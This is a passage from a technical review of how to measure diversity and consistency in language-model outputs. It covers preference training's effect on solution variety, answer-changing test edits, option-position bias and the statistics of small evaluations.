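| Wrong | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| All | 42 | 10 | 32 |

The total number of distinct solutions falls by 76%, mostly because the model makes fewer distinct errors. Of the 32 solutions lost, 28 were errors and 4 were correct. Training removed 93% of the distinct errors and a third of the distinct correct solutions.

The loss of 4 is a net figure. If three of the eight correct solutions after training are new, the model has lost seven of the original twelve, so the tester should match solutions one by one instead of subtracting totals. Even a real loss may not matter to a user who only wants the answer to a sum, though it would matter to one collecting different proofs.

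### Comparing equal numbers of correct samples

The count of 8 can also overstate the trained model's variety, because more of its samples were correct. Say 30 of the 100 samples were correct before training and 90 afterwards. The more correct samples a tester has, the more distinct solutions the tester will find, even if the relative probabilities of those solutions stay the same.

To make a fair comparison, the tester can calculate how many distinct solutions a random 30 of the 90 would contain. If N samples are correct and solution i accounts for n_i of them, the expected number in a random subset of m is

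expected distinct solutions = Σ (1 − C(N − n_i, m) / C(N, m)), summed over the solutions

Each term is the chance that solution i appears at least once in the subset, and it has the same form as the pass@k estimate. If the eight solutions appeared 60, 20, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times, the sum for m = 30 is about 4.7. At 30 correct samples each, the expected number of different solutions has therefore fallen from 12 to about 4.7, a much larger drop than from 12 to 8.

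Both comparisons are useful. Someone who draws 100 answers and discards the wrong ones ends up with 8 solutions instead of 12. The figure of 4.7 measures how much less varied the model's correct answers have become.

Dividing the number of distinct solutions by the number of correct samples doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio falls as the number of correct samples grows. A model that chooses evenly among eight solutions produces about 5.9 distinct ones in ten correct samples, a ratio of 0.59. In 90 correct samples, the same model produces all eight, and the ratio drops to 0.09. Shypula and colleagues had this problem when they compared differently sized sets of valid programs, so they switched to comparing pairs. For the model above, the chance that two correct samples differ is 7/8, however many samples the tester draws.

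### Counting only the outputs that are good enough

Shypula and colleagues tested whether preference training reduces the variety of usable outputs. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task gave the input format and an empty function, and the model decided what to compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every input. The study also used 100 story prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair.

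The models came from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The table compares versions that had only supervised fine-tuning with versions that had preference training (DPO or reinforcement learning). Each figure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages measured in standard deviations. A positive value means the preference-trained models scored higher, and values beyond 0.8 in either direction conventionally count as large.

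| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Diversity regardless of quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Diversity weighted by quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Diversity among valid programs only | −1.31 | not reported |

The preference-trained models look less diverse when quality is ignored but more diverse when it is taken into account. The last row is evidence against the more optimistic reading. Among programs that ran, those from the preference-trained models were less varied, and the effect was larger for reinforcement learning alone (−3.12). The preference-trained models were more diverse overall because they produced many more valid programs.

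That advantage may depend on how many samples the user draws. Suppose one model writes valid programs 20% of the time, spread evenly over 40 different programs, and another does so 80% of the time but produces only 12 different ones. In 32 samples, the first yields about 6 distinct valid programs and the second about 11. In 200 samples, the first yields about 25 and the second no more than 12. Shypula and colleagues drew 32 samples each time, and they suggest further work to check whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner.

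Part of the improvement for code could also come from the scoring rule for programs. As printed, the rule gives a pair 0 if both programs fail or if both run and behave identically, and 1 otherwise, even if only one program runs. A model whose working programs were all identical would then score about 0.18 if 10% of its programs ran and 0.5 if half of them did. The rule for stories avoids this flaw because it multiplies both stories' quality by their dissimilarity, and the improvement was larger there. But that rule relies on a single judge model, which may favour the style that preference training produces.

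"Valid" is also a low bar for code. A function that always returns 1 and another that always returns 2 count as two distinct valid programs. Karouzos and colleagues found that, for Olmo 3, filtering for quality accounted for most of the loss of diversity on one task but very little of it on another.

### Several views in one answer

A model's answers can also vary less because each one covers more views. When asked whether cities should ban cars from their centres, a base model will argue for a ban in some samples and against it in others. A chat model may give every reader the same balanced survey of both positions.

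Researchers call the two arrangements distributional pluralism, in which repeated samples express different views in suitable proportions, and Overton pluralism, in which one response covers the range of reasonable views. The second is named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinion. Dhingra writes that current models tend to favour consolidated answers over variation between responses, citing *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake and colleagues, 2025) among others. Dhingra's review gives no measurements for this, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis to test on each model.

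To test whether training has merged views or dropped them, one could list the distinct views in a large set of base-model answers and count how many appear in a single answer from the trained model. The two sets of text should have the same total length, since a longer answer has room for more views regardless of training. Training has merged the views if a short set of the trained model's answers covers them all, and has dropped any views that never appear.

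Merging doesn't explain all of the narrowing in earlier studies. A request for one metaphor about time leaves nothing to merge, yet the responses in the *Artificial Hivemind* survey still fell into two main groups. Text-davinci-002's stock reply to "are bugs real?", that there was no one answer, counts as Overton pluralism only if the reply also sets out the possible answers.

A merged answer also doesn't show how common each view is. If 90% of people hold one view and 10% hold another, a response with a paragraph on each lets a reader learn both views but doesn't help a researcher simulate the population. Merged answers can also mention every view but recommend the same one each time, and only the recommendation matters to someone who follows the advice.

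### How much variation a task needs

Dhingra's framework, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts tasks by what users need from them. Factual questions call for uniform answers, because if the answers vary, some are wrong ("madness"). Stories and brainstorming call for varied answers ("magic"). Safety rules call for the same behaviour however someone phrases a request ("heaven"). Uniformity is a fault when it erases or stereotypes groups of people ("sin").

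One request can belong to several of these categories. In Dhingra's example, a user asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answers should agree on medical facts and always avoid dangerous doses, but they should cover a range of treatments. A single diversity score for the whole response would mix variation that helps the patient with variation that could cause harm.

Some factual questions also have more than one right answer. "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" could mean Joe Biden or Donald Trump, because the office changed hands on 20 January. A model that always gives the same single name is consistent but incomplete. Programs may differ in structure as long as they produce the same correct result. Personal recommendations should differ between users, but each user's tastes should stay recognisable in the suggestions they get.

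The framework doesn't specify how much variation is enough, and its advice on reasoning is too simple. Dhingra argues that reliable models avoid divergence in their reasoning because some paths lead to errors. That suits a user who will see only one attempt. But the reinforcement learning results show that when a program can check each attempt, a rare line of reasoning may be the only one that solves a problem, so removing it reduces what the model can do. The right amount of variation depends on how the answers will be used as well as on the question.

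### Can a model avoid every error and still cover everything?

So far, errors and valid answers have been separable, at least in principle. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a model that learns only from examples can eliminate all errors while keeping all valid answers. They begin with the extreme case of a model that only outputs "I am a language model", which never hallucinates but is useless for anything else.

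Their mathematical setting treats the valid statements as an infinite set, K. The learner has a list of candidate sets, possibly an endless one, and K is somewhere on it. The learner sees random examples drawn from K. All of them are valid, every member of K has some chance of appearing, and nobody supplies examples of invalid statements. As the number of examples grows, the trained model should meet two requirements with a probability that approaches 1:

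- **Validity** (which they call consistency): everything the model can output belongs to K and is new, in the sense that it was not among the training examples.
- **Breadth**: the model can output every member of K that it hasn't yet seen.

They prove that these requirements conflict for many lists of candidates, namely those where examples alone can't eventually reveal which candidate is K. Earlier work in learning theory showed that most interesting lists are of this kind. The proof covers any model for which a program can determine whether a given string is a possible output, and they show that this includes every model that writes one token at a time. Validity without breadth is always achievable, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

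The proof is by contradiction. If a model met both requirements, its possible outputs would match the unseen part of K exactly. Someone could then test strings against the model to work out which candidate was K, which is impossible for these lists.

For example, suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. However many examples the learner has seen, there are numbers it hasn't seen, and any of them could be the exception. A cautious rule is to leave out the smallest unseen number. If there is an exception, this rule eventually settles on it and makes no more errors. If there isn't one, the rule always leaves out a valid number and never achieves breadth. A rule that leaves nothing out achieves breadth, but if there is an exception, it always includes that invalid number.

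The theorem concerns only which strings a model can output at all, however improbable they are. A model fails on validity if it gives a false sentence even a one-in-a-trillion probability. It can still have breadth when a single sentence gets 99.9% of the probability, provided every other valid sentence gets some of the rest. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a real model with fewer errors must give less varied answers. It also assumes that the training text is entirely true, which no large collection of web text is.

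Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can achieve both validity and breadth, for any list of candidates that can be numbered one by one, if it also sees labelled examples of invalid strings. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide these examples. In principle, then, training on errors can remove them without removing valid answers. But human ratings are a poor substitute for such labels if raters also mark down valid but unfamiliar answers. Kalavasis and colleagues also describe later work by Kleinberg and Wei, whose algorithm eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial part of K, even without negative examples.

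### A candidate for a real gain

Sadrieh's training experiments produced models whose answers varied much less between phrasings, while their accuracy hardly changed. Sadrieh trained four base models on 48 datasets, with several phrasings of each question, and tested them on 11 datasets not used in training. Sadrieh trained all the parameters of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for the two 8B models.

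During training, each phrasing produces a gradient, a list of the changes that would improve the model's answer to that phrasing. Sadrieh found that these gradients often conflict. In the 1B Llama model, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, so averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest fifth of the values in each gradient, picks the direction with the larger total for each parameter, and averages only the values in that direction.

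The table compares Prompt-TIES with ordinary training on shuffled phrasings. The score is the overlap between the model's written answer and the reference answer. The variance columns show conditional local variance, which excludes questions the model never solves.

| Model and method | Average score | Variance | Variance, perfect answers required | Variance, scored by option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
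| Llama 1B, shuffled | 0.522 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.165 |
| Llama 1B, Prompt-TIES | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.151 |
| Qwen 0.6B, shuffled | 0.548 | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.064 |
| Qwen 0.6B, Prompt-TIES | 0.541 | 0.056 | 0.077 | 0.063 |

The variance fell by 41% in the Llama model and 55% in the Qwen model, while their average scores fell by 2.2 and 0.7 points. The 8B models showed no comparable benefit. Prompt-TIES lowered the variance from 0.031 to 0.026 in the larger Llama model and raised it slightly in the larger Qwen model.

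The result is weaker in the other columns. When Sadrieh counted a question as solved only if one of its answers got a perfect score, the reductions shrank to 21% and 40%, so part of the added stability came from questions that the model never answered perfectly. When the test compared the probabilities of the options instead of the written answers, the variance fell by only 8% and 2%. The models wrote more uniform answers, but the correct option's probability relative to the others varied almost as much as before.

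Variance can also fall because a model answers more consistently, even though it is no more accurate overall. For right-or-wrong answers, a question's variance is p − p², where p is the share of phrasings answered correctly. With overall accuracy fixed, the average variance can fall only if the average of p² rises, which requires some questions to move towards always right and others towards always wrong. For example, if two questions start at p = 0.5 and one moves to p = 1 while the other moves to p = 0, accuracy stays at 50% but the average variance drops from 0.25 to zero.

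Sadrieh's six printed examples show this kind of movement. They are questions from COPA, a test in which the model chooses the likelier of two causes or effects. Sadrieh picked the ones on which the ordinary 1B Llama model's answers varied most across seven phrasings. Prompt-TIES raised the number of correct answers from 20 to 29 out of 42. With it, the model gave the same answer under all seven phrasings for four of the questions, and was right on three of them. On the fourth, it concluded that a couple who got engaged then took some time apart instead of planning a wedding.

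In all four unanimous questions, the model chose the second option. Across the six questions, it chose the second option 36 times out of 42, compared with 21 times after ordinary training. The second option was correct in five of the six, so a model that always picked it would have been perfectly consistent and scored 35 out of 42, better than Prompt-TIES. The improvement in these examples could therefore come partly or wholly from a stronger preference for one position.

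Six hand-picked questions can't establish that this happened across the 11 datasets. The model didn't collapse completely, since its answers to the other two questions still varied, but the results don't rule out a partial collapse. Sadrieh used greedy decoding throughout, so the written answers don't show how spread out each output distribution was. Counting how often the model chose each position over all 100 COPA questions, then repeating the test with the two options swapped, would show whether the model had become better at choosing causes and effects or had only come to favor the second option.

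## Tests in which the answer should change

Swapping the two options in Sadrieh's COPA questions would move the correct answer to the other position. Testers can make similar changes to other questions by pairing each harmless rewording with a small edit that changes the correct answer. For example, "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" can be reworded as "Name the planet nearest the Sun", which keeps the answer as Mercury, or edited to "Which planet is farthest from the Sun?", which changes it to Neptune. A model whose outputs have collapsed onto "Mercury" will answer the reworded question correctly but get the edited one wrong.

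### Earlier versions of the idea

Much early work on robustness looked for changes that fool a model without altering the right answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test. The right answers stayed the same, but the average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%.

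Excessive invariance is the opposite fault, in which a model keeps its answer although the right answer has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) built on a definition by Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) to study this fault in classifiers of handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels in an image was enough to turn a 3 into a 5, but developers had trained some of these classifiers to ignore any small change, assuming it couldn't turn one digit into another.

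Tramèr and colleagues made such images automatically by taking a digit, finding the most similar training image of a different digit, and copying over parts of the difference. They also made some by hand, and asked people to label both sets. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its answer on 87% of the standard test images if no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1). On edited images within that limit, its answers matched people's labels 60% of the time for the automatic edits and 12% for the handmade ones.

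People saw a new digit in 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones. A classifier that always kept its original answer would therefore have agreed with them at most about 63% and 12% of the time, and the actual rates were close to these. The guarantee was sound, but it also meant that the classifier would keep reading some 5s as 3s. Classifiers that were more robust to small changes disagreed with people more often on these images.

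Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, studied the same fault in models that answer questions about a passage. They changed the meaning of a question and searched for a version to which the model gave the same answer with an even higher probability. Checking the model's confidence would not have exposed these mistakes.

Two test designs proposed in 2020 became common. A contrast set, from Gardner and colleagues, is a group of nearly identical questions that experts write by making small changes to an existing test question, usually so that the right answer changes. CheckList, from Ribeiro and colleagues, separates invariance tests, in which the answer should stay the same, from directional tests, in which it should move in a known direction. For example, adding "the staff were rude" to a hotel review should not make a model rate the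 review as more positive. *Same Question, Different Answers* credits Ribeiro and colleagues with formalising consistency under rewording through their invariance tests.

### A score for both halves

The simplest way to combine the halves is to subtract one rate of change from the other:

change score = share of answers that change when they should − share of answers that change when they shouldn't

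A model that always answers "B" scores 0 − 0 = 0, although it gets perfect consistency scores. A model that guesses at random among four options changes its answer three times in four after any edit, so it scores 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. A good model might score 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The calculation resembles the discrimination score for paired refusal tests.

The change score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A model that always picked the letter after the correct one would change its answer exactly when the right answer changed, so it would get a perfect score of 1 without ever being correct. Testers should therefore also report how often a model gets the original, the rewording and the edited question all right.

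| Model | Original and rewording both right | Change score | All three versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "B" | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| Random guesser | 6% | 0 | 2% |
| Always the letter after the correct one | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Repeats a memorised answer | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Good model | up to 95% | 0.85 | up to 90% |

Scoring correctness matters because models often repeat the same wrong answer. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models each exam question ten times. At a temperature of 0.3, Mixtral 8x7B gave the same letter at least nine times out of ten on 99% of the questions, and that letter was wrong on 29% of all the questions.

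The subtraction is needed because models often change their answers for no good reason. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% is not evidence of a strong response to gender.

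Yang and colleagues recommend a paraphrase that alters about as many tokens as the edit does, since longer edits probably cause more changes. To test the difference, they resample the questions with replacement 1,000 times and recalculate it each time. When they applied this approach to an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The approach can detect real effects, since it found a clear gender effect when models guessed occupations from short biographies.

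Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a graded measure for models that score how well a caption fits an image. It records how far the score moves when the caption is paraphrased, and how far it drops when a change of object, colour or number makes the caption false. It also counts how often the true caption outscores the false one. Random scoring gives 50%, while a model that gives every caption the same score gets 0%, because a tie doesn't count as a win.

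### Programs, facts and opinions

Ismailov and Asanova gave six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to ten successive edits of 50 programming problems. They ran every program against the original problem's tests. A program that still passed after "max" was changed to "min" was solving the old problem. After edits of this kind, only 54% of the programs failed the old tests.

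Although 54% of the programs failed the old tests, fewer probably solved the new problem, because a program that solves neither problem can fail those tests too. The models failed 8% to 15% of the unedited problems, so the edits raised the failure rate by only about 39 to 46 percentage points. Extended reasoning before answering made no significant difference.

In another experiment, three of the models passed the old tests about 85% of the time even with most of the problem's text removed, as long as the function kept its descriptive name. When a neutral word replaced the name, the figure fell to 65%. The models seem to have matched the names to well-known problems and written the usual solutions.

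*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports a more extreme case in knowledge editing, a technique for changing single facts in a trained model. In its example, the edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but they also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The result was the same when the edit used the negated sentence. A test that only rephrased the first sentence would have counted the edit as a success.

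Opinion questions have no correct answer, but a model that agrees with a statement should disagree with its opposite. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a test by Ceron and colleagues (2024), who took statements from voting advice websites and wrote paraphrases and reversals of them. A model that agrees with whatever it reads would do well on the paraphrases but fail every reversal. Larger models did better than smaller ones but still had difficulty, particularly with the reversals.

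Some personal details should affect the answers to certain questions but not others. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard methods such as reinforcement learning improved responses overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. To reduce these differences, the researchers trained models with a reward calculated on matched pairs of prompts. A model could also reduce them by ignoring personal details altogether, so the evaluation includes separate questions on which those details should change the answer. The trained models still adapted their answers to the details on these questions.

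### Moving the answer options

A model that always picks "B" looks stable until the tester shuffles the options and compares the texts it chose instead of the letters. By that measure, a random shuffle changes the model's answer on about three-quarters of four-option questions and 95% of twenty-option questions. A model that knows the answer should keep choosing the same text, even when the letter labelling it changes.

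Position bias is a preference for a particular letter or place in the list of options. *PageRecall* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions from research papers, describes a system that was right on 84% of 50 questions but chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. The count alone exaggerates the problem, because only eight answers were wrong, so at least 14 of the 22 Ds were correct. The researchers then asked each question with the options in three different orders and took the majority answer. On a separate set of questions, this raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2%, a difference of only two answers.

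*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that 20 models favored certain multiple-choice options. They traced this to the labels, because the models gave extra probability to tokens such as "A" regardless of the option's content. Ovcharov tested this explanation on a Ukrainian exam for judges by replacing the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9% or 10% of the time with all three sets of labels, so position seems to matter more than the label in this model. The labels still had some effect, since its preference for the last option ranged from 31% to 48%.

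Ovcharov separates position bias from knowledge by moving the correct option into each of the four positions in turn. If a model's choice doesn't depend on the options' content, its accuracy for each position equals how often it picks that position. The four accuracies then add up to 100% and average 25%, however strong the position preference. Any average accuracy above 25% must come from the options' content.

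Ovcharov used this method but showed the models only the options, not the question. Sonnet 4.6 was right 12% of the time when the correct option came first and 65% when it came last. Its accuracy across the four positions averaged 36%, above the 25% that position bias alone would give, so it was using the content of the options as well as favouring the last position. GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias but still chose the right answer about half the time, probably because some of the wrong options did not read like real law.

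A model that recognises the right option in this way could pass a shuffling test without using the question. Testers can detect this by keeping the same options and editing the question so that a different option becomes correct.

The order of the options matters most when a model is unsure. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, tested models that choose an answer in a single step, without writing out their reasoning. Shuffling the options changed 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on average across five datasets. Random sampling can't explain this, because the model gives the same answer when a request is repeated. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B changed 44.4% of its answers. When it sorted bank customers' queries by purpose, the share of answers it changed rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with twenty.

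To measure certainty independently of option order, Huang and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B each option alone and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". With twenty options, shuffling them changed about 7% of the answers when the model was almost certain and more than a third when its leading option had a probability below 0.8. Ovcharov hid the question, which makes models less certain, so the resulting figures probably overstate the models' position bias in normal use.

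Huang and colleagues also propose a remedy called Runoff. It uses the separate scores to shortlist a few options, then compares those options in several orders that don't depend on the original order. Shuffling therefore can't change the answer, whether or not it is correct, provided the model responds identically to identical requests. With Runoff, Qwen3-8B never changed an answer on MMLU-Pro after a shuffle, but its accuracy was only 51.6%.

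Models that reason before answering may be less affected. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, in their original and shuffled orders. For the six larger models, 0.5% to 6.2% of answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 25% to 30% for the two small ones. These results are only loosely comparable with Huang's because the models and questions were different.

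Ku concludes that the small models changed their answers randomly when the options were shuffled, partly because about as many answers became right as became wrong. But a model that favoured one letter could produce the same balance, since shuffling moves the correct option to that letter about as often as away from it. The letter counts are better evidence for Ku's conclusion, because no model chose any letter significantly more often than the others.

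*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested models that process video and sound. Between 75% and 95% of its misleading questions never received a correct answer in any of three option orders. Shuffling the options ruled out position bias as the cause of these systematic failures, but shuffling alone can't show whether collapse or a learned error caused them.

### Problems with new numbers

A mathematics problem can supply many answer-changing edits if testers turn it into a template. They replace its names and numbers with slots, and a program fills the slots and calculates the new answer. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one from GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates based on GSM8K. In one version of that problem, a cook peels 5 onions a minute and sautés 20 onions in 8 minutes. Peeling and then sautéing 100 onions takes

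100/5 + (100/20) × 8 = 60 minutes

Changing the cook's name should leave the answer at 60, while changing 100 onions to 120 should raise it to 72. A model that repeats a memorised 60 fails the second version, but one that has memorised the calculation for this story would still pass, because the template keeps the logic fixed. Testing for that requires a different question, such as how much longer the sautéing takes than the peeling, for which the answer is 20 minutes.

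Testers usually draw variants from a template at random. Mondorf and colleagues show that this can overstate robustness, because a random sample may miss the variants a model fails on. Their method, logic-preserving difficulty scaling, searches for those variants. It averages the model's activations over a response and measures how far this average is from the averages for correct responses to the same template. A large distance suggests that the reasoning has gone wrong. In each of 15 rounds, the search changes one slot at a time, adds a few random variants, and keeps the 16 most difficult variants found so far.

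Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy was 2.2% lower on random variants than on the original problems, and 9.0% lower on variants found by the search. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the losses were 9.7% and 17.6%. Random variants give a better estimate of average performance, while the search shows how badly a model can do on problems with the same logic. Neither loss measures memorisation alone, because some numbers make the arithmetic harder. The models date from 2024, so current models may lose different amounts.

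### Faults in the edits

An edit meant to change the right answer may not change it. In the digit experiments, people saw a new digit in only 37% of the automatically edited images, even at the larger brightness limit. If only 80% of a tester's edits change the right answer, a perfect model changes its answer 80% of the time, and a model that changes its answer after every edit scores higher. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the right answer changed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always rates harmless changes as smaller than answer-changing ones is as hard as building a perfect classifier. People therefore need to check the edits, or at least a sample of them.

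Even people may disagree about what an edit requires. In one of Ismailov and Asanova's problems, the task is to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When they replaced "characters" with "phonemes" or "morphemes", every model still split the text at the spaces. Ismailov and Asanova count this as reverting to the old problem. But the runs between spaces are the same whatever units they contain, so splitting there may have been sensible.

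Unnatural text also makes test results harder to interpret. When Jia and Liang allowed ungrammatical strings of words as distractions, the average score of four models fell to 7%. This exposes a weakness that ordinary users will rarely trigger. A model may also change its answer because an edit made the sentence awkward, and the tester may mistake this for attention to meaning. An equally awkward control paraphrase would reveal this, since it keeps the original meaning and the answer should stay the same.

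Developers can also train models on the test format. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on difficult variants it had got wrong, and its accuracy on templates not used in training rose from 69.3% to 83.0%. The model may have improved at mathematics, or it may have adapted to the style of these templates, since the training and test problems came from the same collection.

Training on paired questions could also teach a shortcut. If most of the answer-changing edits add the word "not", a model can learn to switch its answer whenever that word appears. Testers can catch this with edits that add "not" without changing the answer. For example, the answer to "Which planet, not counting Pluto, is closest to the Sun?" is still Mercury.

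## Combining the tests in one evaluation

Editing a question can show that a model's answer is fixed, but not why. A model trained to refuse a topic and a model that has collapsed onto one answer may each give the same reply before and after the edit. To find the cause, a tester has to combine several tests, and their order matters because each result affects how to interpret the next.

### The order of the tests

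The evaluation measures accuracy first because a consistency score can't be interpreted without it. A model that always gives the same reply or always refuses could not get 90% of questions right when the correct answers vary widely from question to question. Low accuracy rules out genuine robustness and leaves collapse, suppression, learned errors and uncertainty as possible explanations.

The tester then measures consistency separately on the questions the model solved and those it didn't. An uncertain model tends to give different wrong answers to different phrasings, so high agreement on unsolved questions makes uncertainty an unlikely explanation for the errors. The tester sorts the questions by the model's answers to the original wording and measures agreement only among its answers to the rephrasings, so that the two steps use different answers. If "solved" instead meant right under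 all five phrasings, consistency on solved questions would be 100% by definition.

The tester next makes the edits that should change the answer. These expose memorised answers on solved questions and help to separate a learned error from a fixed reply on unsolved ones. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital will still answer "Wellington" when the question is changed to ask about New Zealand, whereas a collapsed or suppressed model tends to repeat its earlier answer. The tester can then calculate the change score for each group of questions by subtracting needless changes from needed ones.

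Repeated sampling at a temperature above zero rules out greedy decoding as the source of the stability. It may also reveal correct answers that the model rarely gives, which pass@k and leak@k measure. If these answers appear more often than they would by guessing, the model probably has the knowledge.

The last step is to compare the results with those of a reference model, ideally the same model just before the training in question. Without this comparison, a tester can't tell whether training narrowed the answers or they were always narrow. A model from another developer is a weaker reference, because it also differs in size, data and chat template.

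### What 200 questions can show

The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of similar questions. For an accuracy of p on n questions, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 questions and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors from the estimate, from 33% to 47%. Two models tested on separate sets of this size would have to differ by almost 10 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

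Asking each question in five phrasings produces 1,000 answers, but using n = 1,000 in the formula would give 1.5 points, which is too small. Rephrasings of one question are not independent, because a model that fails one of them will probably fail the others. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right under any phrasing of 75 questions and a 10% chance on the other 125. Its accuracy is again 40%. The variance between questions is 0.15 and the average variance within a question is 0.09, so the standard error is

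√((0.15 + 0.09/5) / 200) = 2.9 points

Four extra phrasings per question have therefore reduced the error only from 3.5 to 2.9 points.

A clustered bootstrap handles this without a formula. The tester draws 200 questions at random with replacement, keeps all phrasings of each question together, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of how well models recall obscure and conflicting information, compares two temperature settings using a clustered bootstrap and McNemar's test. McNemar's test uses only the questions whose results differ between the two conditions and checks whether more changed in one direction than the other. If 12 questions go from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, the p-value is 0.08, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

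### Comparing models of equal accuracy

Researchers studying image classifiers had earlier faced the problem of separating robustness from accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers on a standard set of images and on sets that differed from it in natural ways, such as photographs that other researchers had collected later. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the new images, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

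To make a fair comparison, they fitted a curve to 78 models that had no special robustness training. The curve predicts a model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the standard ones. Effective robustness is the part that the curve doesn't predict:

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − accuracy predicted from the standard test

If the curve predicted 68% for the first model and 80% for the second, their effective robustness would be +7 and −4 points.

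A model with positive effective robustness can still be wrong more often than the same model without special training. Some of the classifiers had been trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to an image. On sets of nearly identical video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, meaning they were steadier than their accuracy predicted. But among models with one common design, this training lowered accuracy on the most difficult frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the special training changes a model's accuracy on the new images.

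In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) examined the link between accuracy and consistency in nine language models. They took 100 questions from each of six datasets and ran every question in 24 versions, which varied the wording, the number of worked examples, the temperature and the amount of random noise in the prompt. A question counted as consistent only if all 24 answers matched. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. They concluded that robustness mostly follows from mastering a task, and that researchers may be able to put less effort into measuring it separately.

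Much of this relationship probably reflects differences between datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on film reviews to 45% on graduate-level science, and the easy tasks had both high accuracy and high consistency. Differences between datasets don't help someone choose between two equally accurate models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate, but gpt-oss-120b answered consistently on 78% of questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%. With 100 questions, each consistency figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

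The relationship also does not hold for very weak models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed an existing table-reading benchmark that measures robustness as one minus the gap between a model's best and worst scores on each question. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of fourteen models (4%) and the highest robustness (0.63). Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate at 47%, had a robustness of 0.59. Like the variance of correctness, this measure counts near-constant failure as stability. In an appendix, they avoid this problem in their own data by separating consistent success from consistent failure.

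In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) measure several kinds of stability instead of accuracy. They varied the politeness, length and amount of typing noise in factual questions and gave the different versions to eleven models under greedy decoding. They measured how much the wording, meaning and style of the answers changed. For some models, they also measured changes in internal activations and in the entropy of the token probabilities. Lower scores are better, so a model that gave the same reply to every question would score perfectly on wording and meaning.

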